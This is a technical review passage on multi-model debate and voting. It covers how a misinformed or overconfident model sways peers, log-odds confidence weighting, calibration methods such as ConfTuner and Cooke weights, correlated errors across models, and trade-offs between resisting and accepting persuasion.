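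The misinformed copy disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Uninformed copies, which had not read the passage, disagreed with each other in only 7% to 39%. When two copies disagreed, though, a copy was no more likely to adopt the misinformed copy's answer than an uninformed peer's. Between the first and second turns, it was less likely to adopt the misinformed copy's answer, partly because an uninformed copy that disagreed was usually right.

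As an illustration with made-up numbers in this range, suppose a misinformed copy disagrees with its peer 80% of the time and wins over the peer in 20% of those cases. It then changes the peer's answer in 16% of all cases. An uninformed copy that disagrees 20% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those cases changes the peer's answer in 6% of all cases. The misinformed copy has more influence overall, although each of its attempts is less likely to succeed.

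This could also happen in the Swedish example. Models A and B both answered 1967, so neither gave the other a reason to change its answer. Only Model C disagreed, and its wrong date could have spread for that reason even if its stated 99% confidence had no effect. Becker and colleagues showed that a wrong answer can spread without any additional effect of sounding certain, but they didn't vary confidence, so their results don't rule out such an effect.

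Peers that disagreed with the misinformed copy adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Selection may explain part of this difference. When the misinformed copy speaks first, the others can read its answer before giving their own, so those that still disagree have already rejected it once.

When one of three copies had read the misleading passage, debate was never significantly more accurate than a majority vote among the three copies' independent answers. On moral questions, debate that ended in a vote was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than voting without debate. Without debate, two correct answers can outvote a wrong one because no copy can change its answer after seeing the others. When two or all three copies had read the passage, voting without debate mostly repeated the error. Debate was up to 24 points more accurate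 in these cases for GLM and GPT-OSS, though Llama benefited on fewer kinds of question.

Over several turns, these groups tended to settle on an answer without drifting further toward the wrong one. The steady drift seen in the simulated populations therefore does not occur in every debate, even when one participant starts with false information.

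## Can a group safely weight votes by stated confidence?

A group of models can vote on the answers they gave before reading one another's, which keeps errors from spreading through discussion. In the Swedish example, an equal vote then gives the right year, because models A and B answered 1967 and only model C answered 1963. But an equal vote fails when mistaken models outnumber correct ones, so some systems give more confident models more weight. In theory, this weighting is the best way to vote if the models' confidence is calibrated and their errors are independent. However, language models are often miscalibrated, and they often make the same errors as one another.

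### The ideal weight

Suppose a question has two possible answers, 1967 and 1963, which are equally likely before anyone votes. Model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is correct, and the models make their errors independently. If the answer is 1967, the model votes for 1967 with probability $p_i$. If the answer is 1963, it votes for 1967 by mistake, with probability $1 - p_i$. By Bayes' rule, each vote for 1967 multiplies the odds of 1967 by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for 1963 divides them by the voter's own ratio:

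$$\frac{\Pr(1967 \mid \text{votes})}{\Pr(1963 \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes } 1967} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{j \text{ votes } 1963} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln \frac{\Pr(1967 \mid \text{votes})}{\Pr(1963 \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_{i \text{ votes } 1967} w_i - \sum_{j \text{ votes } 1963} w_j, \qquad w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The group should therefore add up the weights for each answer and choose the answer with the larger total. Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often, because this one always picks the more probable answer.

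A model that is right 50% of the time gets a weight of 0, since its vote carries no information. The weight is 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. At 30% it is −0.85, because a vote from a model that is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. At 100% the weight is infinite, so a single vote would override any number of others. This is a practical problem because some small models state exactly 100% for most of their answers.

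Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use this rule to combine two models. If both give the same answer with confidence $c_1$ and $c_2$, the combined confidence is

$$\frac{c_1 c_2}{c_1 c_2 + (1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

Two models that agree at 80% each would give a combined confidence of 94%.

### One overconfident vote

Suppose models A and B's hedged answers amount to 70% confidence each, while C states 99%. Taken at face value, the odds in favor of 1963 are

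$$\frac{0.99/0.01}{(0.7/0.3)^2} = \frac{99}{5.44} \approx 18$$

which is a probability of 95%. If C is in fact right only 70% of the time when it states 99%, its vote merely cancels one of the others. The odds fall to 3 to 7, and the probability of 1963 is 30%. One miscalibrated voter has reversed the result. For 1963 to be the better choice, C would have to be right more than 84% of the time when it states 99%.

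Systems that weight votes by confidence don't all use the ideal weight, and the choice of formula matters a lot here. The table shows the results of applying six rules to the same three answers.

| Rule | Total for 1967 | Total for 1963 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 2 | 1 | 1967 |
| Add up the stated confidence behind each answer | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1967 |
| Average the models' probabilities for each answer | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1963 |
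| ReConcile's rescaled weights | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1963 |
| Ideal weights, with confidence at face value | 1.69 | 4.60 | 1963 |
| Ideal weights, with C's real accuracy of 70% | 1.69 | 0.85 | 1967 |

Adding up stated confidence gives the right year partly because it differs so little from a simple majority vote. When fewer than nine models choose between two answers and all state between 80% and 100% confidence, as many do, the majority always wins under this rule, and the weights can only break ties. Averaging probabilities is riskier because it also counts the 30% that A and B each assign to the other answer. The rule that is best for calibrated voters gives C the most power.

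Studies of people found that relying on confidence can make a group's answers better or worse. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people look for a faint visual target and discuss their disagreements. Pairs did better than their better member when the two were about equally good at the task, but worse when one was much less able. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Asher Koriat (2012) took the more confident person's answer without any discussion. This usually beat the better individual, but on questions that most people get wrong, the more confident person was more likely to be wrong, and the rule made the results worse.

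### Rescaled weights

An early system for language models already included a correction for overconfidence. In *ReConcile* (2023), Chen, Saha and Bansal had three different chat models discuss a question over several rounds and then vote. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a smaller weight before adding up the votes:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.8 |
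| 80% to 89% | 0.5 |
| Above 60% but below 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

These steps spread out figures that would otherwise crowd together near the top. They also give a very confident model more relative influence, since 99% counts for more than two and a half times as much as 70%. That is why C wins under this rule in the example. The steps are the same for every model, so they can't correct for one model being much more overconfident than another.

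### Do confidence weights help in practice?

Zhang and colleagues ran a small voting test on the same eight classification tasks they used to compare stated and token-level confidence. They drew 16 answers to each question from one small model, gpt-4.1-nano. A plain majority vote got 73.1% right. Accuracy was 75.3% when the model also rated its confidence in each answer and they counted "very confident" answers as three votes, "moderately confident" as two and "uncertain" as one. It was 78.3% when they used confidence scores from 0 to 10 as weights.

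A gain of five points is large for such a simple change, and the finer scale may have helped because its scores varied more. But the plain vote came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the answers may have differed too. All the votes came from one model, which avoids the problem in the Swedish example, where one voter is more overconfident than the others. Zhang and colleagues present the result as an illustration and recommend checking the weights on the intended task before using them.

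Stated confidence did less well in another experiment with repeated answers from one model. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways. One method, GRPO, rewarded only correct answers. Another, RLCR, also penalized the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, to improve the model's calibration.

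Their own method, RLCM, works on the reasoning before the answer. Training cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and has the model answer several times from each point. A small classifier uses the model's activations at those points to estimate the chance of a correct answer. The reward increases when the classifier gives higher estimates at points that usually lead to correct answers than at points that usually don't. This teaches the system to separate good reasoning from bad within one attempt, without requiring any estimate to match a particular success rate.

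The table gives average accuracy over the test sets.

| Training method | Source of confidence | One answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Classifier | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| RLCM | Classifier | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |

Only one model's votes were weighted by its stated confidence, and the weighting lowered its score by 0.8 percentage points, even though its training was meant to improve calibration. Wang and colleagues describe its confidence figures as coarse and confined to a narrow range. The figures were also still too high, with an average calibration error of 0.189 on the math tests. The loss is probably because a vote needs confidence that discriminates between answers to the same question, and better calibration doesn't guarantee that. The differences are small, but they suggest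 that developers should test whether weighting by confidence improves the vote rather than rely on a good calibration score.

### Weights earned on test questions

A group can also base each model's influence on its past performance. Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind for panels of human experts, who first answer test questions with known answers. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted it to language models. Each model states a probability for every answer option. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option on $N$ test questions:

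$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p_i(\text{correct answer to question } j)$$

The group averages the models' probabilities with weights proportional to $e^{s_i}$. Zheng and Zhang compute a separate set of weights for each subject, so a model can have a lot of influence on biology questions and little on law questions.

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose A and B state 70% on two-option test questions and are right 70% of the time, while C states 99% and is also right 70% of the time. Each wrong answer adds ln 0.01, or −4.6, to C's total, but only ln 0.3, or −1.2, to A's or B's. The average scores are −0.61 for A and B and −1.39 for C, which give weights of about 41%, 41% and 19%. The weighted average then puts 57% on 1967 and 43% on 1963, so the group chooses the right year. With equal weights it would have chosen 1963. All three models are equally accurate,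 so C loses influence only because it overstates its confidence.

Zheng and Zhang tested this on multiple-choice exams with a strong panel of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) and a mixed panel that added four others. They used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to measure accuracy.

| Method | Mixed panel, MMLU | Mixed panel, MMLU-Pro | Strong panel, MMLU | Strong panel, MMLU-Pro |
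|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.5% | 88.0% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| Majority vote | 92.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% | 87.0% |
| Equal average of stated probabilities | 92.1% | 83.8% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| Cooke weights | 94.3% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |

The equal average, which takes every model's stated probabilities at face value, did slightly worse than a majority vote in all four columns. Stated confidence helped only after test questions were used to measure how far to trust each model. Cooke weights beat majority voting by 2.0 and 3.6 points in the mixed panel. With three strong models, the weights made less difference, and the majority vote was marginally better on MMLU.

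The weights also limited the damage from models that were confidently wrong. In one test, Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong on economics. A majority vote got 71.6% of the economics questions right, an equally weighted average 67.4%, and Cooke weights 88.9%. The method reduced the artificial models' influence sharply in economics and less in other subjects.

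Cooke weights need test questions with known answers that resemble the questions the group will face. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% with five test questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. But a developer who has such questions could also use them to find the best single model. On MMLU-Pro, that model did as well as the weighted panel of seven and cost much less to run. The panel made fewer confident mistakes, however. It gave a wrong answer more than 70% probability on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for the best single model.

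### Panels of judges

Developers also use groups of models as judges, to decide which of two responses is better. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error. A majority vote and a confidence-weighted vote both reached 80.0% accuracy. That would be expected if most judges state high confidence, because adding up similar numbers is nearly the same as counting votes. A more elaborate method, weighting by entropy, reached 81.7%, or six more pairs judged correctly.

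Mistral-Nemo, one of the models tested, picked the correct response only 20% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 94%. A confidence-weighted vote would count its choice almost in full, even though the ideal rule, given that record, would count it as evidence for the other response.

Tian and colleagues also tried replacing the vote with a model that read every judge's verdict, explanation and stated confidence, then made the final decision. With Qwen3-235B as the decider, accuracy rose to 86.3%. It overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 49.7%, about chance, because it overruled the majority correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times. Reading the explanations can therefore help much more than weighting the votes, but it leaves the decision to one model, which the explanations may mislead. DeepSeek-R1 reached 85.4% without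 a panel when the researchers asked it for ten verdicts on each pair and took the most common one.

### When models make the same mistakes

Shared errors would remain a problem even if every model were perfectly calibrated. As with debating until they agree, voting gains nothing from models that always make the same mistakes, and their agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right. When three models that are each right 70% of the time agree on a two-option question, they are right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they share all their errors.

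Models can come to share errors by discussing a question, but they also share many before any discussion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of leaderboard questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies, so a group of the best available models may be less diverse than its mix of companies suggests.

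*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found the same tendency in a small comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong, they would match by chance 31% of the time, or on about five questions. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 also matched GPT-4.1 more often than chance would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. All four models were marked wrong on six of the questions, though some of the official answers may have been flawed and the models' shared answers correct.

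*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* concludes that the error patterns of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro diverge, but its significance tests suggest a good deal of overlap. The models made only 5, 8 and 9 errors, respectively, on 233 exam questions. The tests depend on how many questions only one of two models got wrong, and the reported values imply that Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions GPT-5.1 missed. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap in each comparison would be less than one question. The numbers are tiny, and the models may simply have found the same questions hard, but these results are not a good example of independent voting.

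### Discounting for shared evidence

Shared errors make the ideal formula overconfident even when each model's confidence is accurate. Elahi and colleagues measured this with pairs of open models on five question sets, using both stated and token-level confidence. Each pair answered, read each other's reasoning and answered again. A program first recalibrated each model's confidence on questions with known answers, and kept a model's second answer only if the model's confidence had risen enough. It then combined the two models' answers with the log-odds rule.

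The combined confidence was too high, so the researchers multiplied the total log-odds by a discount $w$. For two models that agree, with $\sigma$ as the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, the combined confidence becomes

$$c = \sigma\left( w \left[ \ln\frac{c_1}{1-c_1} + \ln\frac{c_2}{1-c_2} \right] \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two models' evidence were independent, it would need no discount, so $w$ would be 1. If the second model only repeated the first, with the same confidence, $w$ should be 0.5, because the pair should be no more confident than either model alone. The best-fitting value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median, two models that agree at 80% have a combined confidence of 86%, compared with 94% under independence.

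The discount reduced the calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated their confidence. Part of the correction may reflect the discussion between the models, and part may reflect errors they would have shared anyway. The combination also ranked its answers by reliability better than ordinary debate did. It helped less with accuracy, which ranged from 0.9 points below the best single model to 3.4 points above it, depending on the questions.

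With two models, a common discount changes the final confidence but not the chosen answer. In a larger group, shared errors can also change which answer is best. Suppose A and B choose 1967 at 70% each, and C chooses 1963 at 75%, all perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, 1967 wins by 1.69 to 1.10 in summed log-odds. If B is a copy of A that always gives the same answer, their two votes provide only one model's evidence, and 1963 should win by 1.10 to 0.85. A developer has to measure which models fail together, because stated confidence doesn't include that information.

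### Agreement as evidence

A group that trusts agreement instead of unreliable stated confidence can still be misled, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examines repeated answers from one model at a time, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate course. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 40 of 50 attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

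Many of these errors recurred no matter who ran the test. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tried GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. Agreement could also reflect an option's position rather than its content. When the researcher shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them.

Agreement was more useful for saving computation. A program that stopped sampling once the answers agreed would have needed 60% fewer samples with the same accuracy, though it would still have reached the same wrong answers.

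Agreement between different models can mislead in a similar way. Researchers at HSE University in St. Petersburg asked ten models to judge 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. Medical specialists helped label the claims. Naked Science's Russian news report *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* summarizes the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The three strongest models agreed on 90 claims, and 31% of those shared verdicts were wrong. A vote among the three was right 67.6% of the time, about the same as one reliable model.

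Independent voters would produce very different figures. Three independent models that were each right 68% of the time would agree on about 35% of two-option questions, and would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed. With three options, they would agree even less often. The three models in the study agreed on 83% of the claims and were right on 69% of those, so unanimity was barely more reliable than the vote as a whole.

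In most of these errors, the models hedged rather than confidently asserting something false. Dmitry Beskromny, a commentator not involved in the research, says in the Russian magazine Эксперт's article *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья* that 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts called a claim "disputed" when the specialists had labeled it true or false. According to Naked Science, the models used that label in almost 60% of their verdicts, although it was correct for only 26% of the claims. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 87% to 96% of the time.

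One of the claims was that a rosehip infusion raises blood sugar. The specialists labeled it false, but the models labeled it disputed on the grounds that someone might add sugar or honey. Models that agree can all be too cautious, as well as too confident. Weighting votes by stated confidence would not necessarily help, because a model can state 95% confidence that a claim is disputed.

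## What keeps a confident wrong answer from prevailing?

Besides weighting votes, a developer can handle a model like C by training it to state lower confidence, correcting its stated confidence before A and B read it, training A and B to be harder to mislead, or arranging the work so that persuasion matters less. Researchers have tried all of these, and most help to some degree, but making a model resist wrong answers often makes it resist right ones too.

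### Training the speaker

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned models to state figures closer to their real chance of being right. The model answers a question and begins a line with "Confidence:". At that point, the program reads the probability $q_i$ that the model assigns to each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100. It then marks the answer as right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$) and computes a loss, which training reduces:

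$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left( y - \frac{i}{100} \right)^2$$

This is the Brier score averaged over every figure the model might have stated. To see why it favors honest figures, suppose the model has a chance $\eta$ of being right and states $c$. Its expected squared error is

$$\eta (1-c)^2 + (1-\eta) c^2 = (c - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the expected loss is lowest when $c = \eta$. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected loss of 0.294 if it states 99%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.21 if it states 70%. If the loss were the distance between $c$ and the outcome without squaring, its expected value would be $0.7 - 0.4c$, and the model would do best by stating 100%.

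ConfTuner's expected loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole number nearest to $\eta$. The method needs the right answers to the training questions, but no estimate of how confident the model should be. It also computes the loss for all 101 figures on every question. The reinforcement learning that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried had a similar reward, but the model learned only from the figures it generated. ConfTuner adjusts even a rarely used figure on every question, though only slightly, because the adjustment is proportional to the figure's probability.

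The table shows averages over five question sets, one of which came from the same source as the training questions.

| Model | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Training took four minutes on four graphics processors and used 2,000 questions. SaySelf, an older method that samples 100 answers per question, took two hours. Calibration improved a great deal, but the trained models still often failed to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On one set of reasoning questions, the trained Ministral had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

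The training also improved how well Llama expressed uncertainty in words. When Li and colleagues asked the trained model to do this without numbers, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". GPT-4o translated these phrases into percentages, which had a calibration error of 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained model. The trained Llama also rated GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had a lower calibration error than GPT-4o's own (0.097 against 0.164). A developer who can't retrain a commercial model could therefore attach a second model's confidence ratings to its answers, although these ratings were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628).

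Li and colleagues did not test their models in debates. Since hedged answers persuade less than plain ones, training only A and B could put them at a further disadvantage against C.

### Correcting the figure on its way to the peers

A program can also leave the speaker alone and change the number that its peers read. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, did this for pairs of models. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Both answered separately and then took turns for two more rounds, so each question required six replies. The program replaced each raw score $s$ with a calibrated one:

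$$c = \sigma(As + B)$$

Here $\sigma$ again turns log-odds into a probability. The program fitted $A$ and $B$ separately for each model, on questions with known answers. Fitting each model separately addresses a weakness of ReConcile's rescaled weights, which treat every model as equally overconfident. If C is right 70% of the time when it states 99%, its peers would see a figure near 70%.

Here is the final accuracy of debates without confidence and of debates with calibrated stated confidence:

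| Questions | With Llama, none | With Llama, calibrated | With Phi-4, none | With Phi-4, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic | 62.1% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Mixed reasoning | 73.0% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Exams (MMLU) | 78.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Competition math | 69.3% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

The gains run from 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points. Part of them may come from how the program chose the final answer. When two debaters disagreed, the program picked an answer at random if they had no confidence scores, and took the more confident model's answer if they did. But the individual debaters' final answers were also more accurate with scores. On the exam questions, Llama's final accuracy was 76.7% without confidence scores and 83.1% with them.

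Llama got 82.0% of those questions right without debate, so calibrated confidence mostly prevented debate from lowering its accuracy. On long arithmetic, Phi-4 alone got 76.0%, better than either kind of debate in the table. Lin and Hooi did not compare their method with a vote among six independent answers, which would have needed about as many replies as their method.

### Does it matter whether peers see the confidence?

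*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) reports a different result for groups of 6 to 24 models, mostly from one family. The models read how many of their peers had chosen each option, with or without the peers' average confidence. Showing the confidence did not change how often a group settled on a wrong answer and became sure of it. Hu notes that *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reported the same result using logic puzzles.

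Raw confidence scores may contain too little information to matter. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, the program listed the most confident peer first, which could have given that peer extra influence. But most of the scores were exactly 100, so the order was largely arbitrary, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that models followed the most common answer, whoever came first. Lin and Hooi's scores, by contrast, were calibrated separately for two different models, so they could give each debater information about the other. The experiments also differ in their models and group sizes, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, hiding raw scores does little to harm or protect a group, because models are persuaded mainly by how many peers agree.

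### Training a group to use confidence

Even a well-calibrated figure is useless if its readers ignore it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained small models both to state better figures and to take account of their peers' figures. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 10, which the program converted to a number $w$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

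$$r = \lambda_1 z + \lambda_2 \left[ z \ln w + (1-z) \ln(1-w) \right]$$

up to scaling. The first term rewards right answers after reading the peers, and the second, like the Brier score, is best on average when $w$ equals the chance of being right. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that confidence can remove the limit in *Debate or Vote*, which is that the average belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. In the earlier example, the belief has a total weight of 10, with 60% on the right answer. If three of five copies answer correctly and every answer counts equally, that share stays at 60%. If each right answer instead adds a weight of 0.9 and each wrong one adds 0.5, the share rises to 8.7 out of 13.7, or 64%. It stays at 60% if every copy states 95% confidence, and falls if the wrong copies are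 more confident than the right ones. The proof assumes that confident answers are more likely to be right, which is often untrue of untrained models.

A separate change made the debate's first answers more varied. The program sampled ten answers and kept five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The next table shows the reported accuracy, averaged over six question sets.

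| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Replies per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% | 5 |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% | 25 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% | 30 |
| The same, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% | 30 |
| The same, trained with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% | 30 |

The full method beat majority voting on every question set, by 0.2 to 6.2 points and by about 2 on average. The confidence reward added roughly 1.4 points over the same training without it. Llama's largest gain, 6.2 points on graduate-level science, was almost as large without the reward.

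This study is some of the best evidence that debate with stated confidence can beat a vote, but the vote had only five answers from an untrained model. The debates used six times as many replies, and the models also had to read the other copies' text before each later reply. A vote among 30 answers might have narrowed the gap. All the debaters in a group were copies of one model, so the study doesn't show whether models trained this way would discount an untrained outsider that always states 99% confidence.

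### Training the listener

Telling A and B to stand firm would protect them from C, but would also keep them from accepting a correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to resist wrong answers and still accept corrections. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. In some replies, the model tried to persuade the other by logic, emotion or credibility. In others, it gave in or held out.

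The replies formed a tree of possible conversations. Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \,\in\, \text{next replies}} s(y')$$

The researchers compared replies to the same previous turn and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply. They used equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it. They then tested Llama 3.1 70B on new conversations. Half challenged a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest challenged a wrong answer with the correct one.

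| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Models trained only to resist persuasion almost never accepted corrections. They also didn't keep more of their right answers, probably because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. A developer who tested only with false arguments would still have wrongly preferred this training to balanced training. On that test, it cut the rate of misinformed answers from 61% to 15%, while balanced training cut it to 23%.

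When a 70B model without balanced training discussed trivia with an 8B model, the pair did much worse if the 70B model spoke first, because it was then also the first to read and react to the other model's answer. Balanced training removed most of this difference and raised average accuracy across both speaking orders from 71.7% to about 74%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined when a trained 8B model changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted its decision in 96% of cases. How confident the two replies sounded had no significant effect. Training had apparently taught the model to rely on its own estimate of which answer was more plausible. This would protect A and B against C's confident tone, but not against a wrong date they find plausible themselves.

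### Resistance at the cost of correction

Prompting is easier than training, but prompts that help with one of the two goals seem to hurt the other. Hussain and Nielbo tested several prompts on the same 23 models whose conformity they had measured. They tracked resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when four peers answer wrongly, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when four peers answer correctly. The table shows how each prompt changed both on the MMLU exam questions, in percentage points.

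| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate, which adds a dissenting peer with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration, which asks for a specific reason to change | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |

These five points and the result for no intervention lie close to a single descending line, which explains 88% of the variation on MMLU and 80% and 90% on the other two question sets. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to favor neither the model's answer nor its peers', but its result is also close to the line. They argue that a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look the same in the prompt, so an instruction can only make the model trust all peers more or all peers less.

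Reflection prevents 7.9 harmful revisions per hundred cases in which a model is right and its peers are wrong, but it also prevents 15.3 beneficial ones per hundred cases in which the model is wrong and its peers are right. It raises accuracy only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. That could be true of a strong model among weak ones, but Reflection would usually lower a weak model's accuracy.

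Balanced training improved both measures in the 70B model, which is better than this line would suggest. But it changed the model's weights, and may have taught the model to use knowledge that a prompt does not bring out. Later work found that training often involves a trade-off too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence. They then checked whether the models still corrected wrong answers after reading a note with supporting evidence.

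After the training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 32.9 percentage points fewer of its right answers on fact-checking questions, but it also corrected 53.7 points fewer of its wrong answers after reading the evidence. The training reduced unsupported changes in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made the models worse at using evidence, though sometimes by only a few points. Training models both to resist unsupported changes and to use evidence failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. But the two goals don't always conflict, since the same Llama model improved at both on questions about obscure people and works.

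Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components take part in both behaviors. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) came to a similar conclusion. The models they tested deferred to users even when no approval was at stake, and the components behind this deference also mattered for using new information in general. These studies concern users instead of peers, but they suggest that resistance is hard to train by itself because a model that is less ready to accept claims from its prompt will also be less ready to accept true ones.

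### A filter needs to know who was right

A program might instead let models revise freely and then block the bad revisions. Hu argues that this is much harder than it sounds, because a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. To block only harmful revisions, a filter has to determine whether the first answer was right, which is the same problem that confidence was supposed to solve.

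A filter that relies on a model's confidence or internal signals can work only as well as those signals separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured how well each does this in four models, using AUROCs.

| Model | Self-knowledge, school science | Filter, school science | Self-knowledge, misconceptions | Filter, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
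| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The filter did better than self-knowledge only for Gemma on school science, where it had just 35 revisions to judge. Combining stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities did not help on average. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for revising had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The limit also applied to larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, self-knowledge leveled off at roughly 0.73 to 0.83 on most tests from 7 billion parameters upward.

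One filter blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a group makes 60 harmful revisions and 40 beneficial ones, and that the filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 80% of the beneficial ones. Three harmful and eight beneficial revisions get through, for a net gain of five right answers. Accepting every revision would lose 20 right answers, so the filter improves the result by 25. Refusing every revision would achieve 20 of those 25, so most of the filter's benefit in this example comes from discouraging change.

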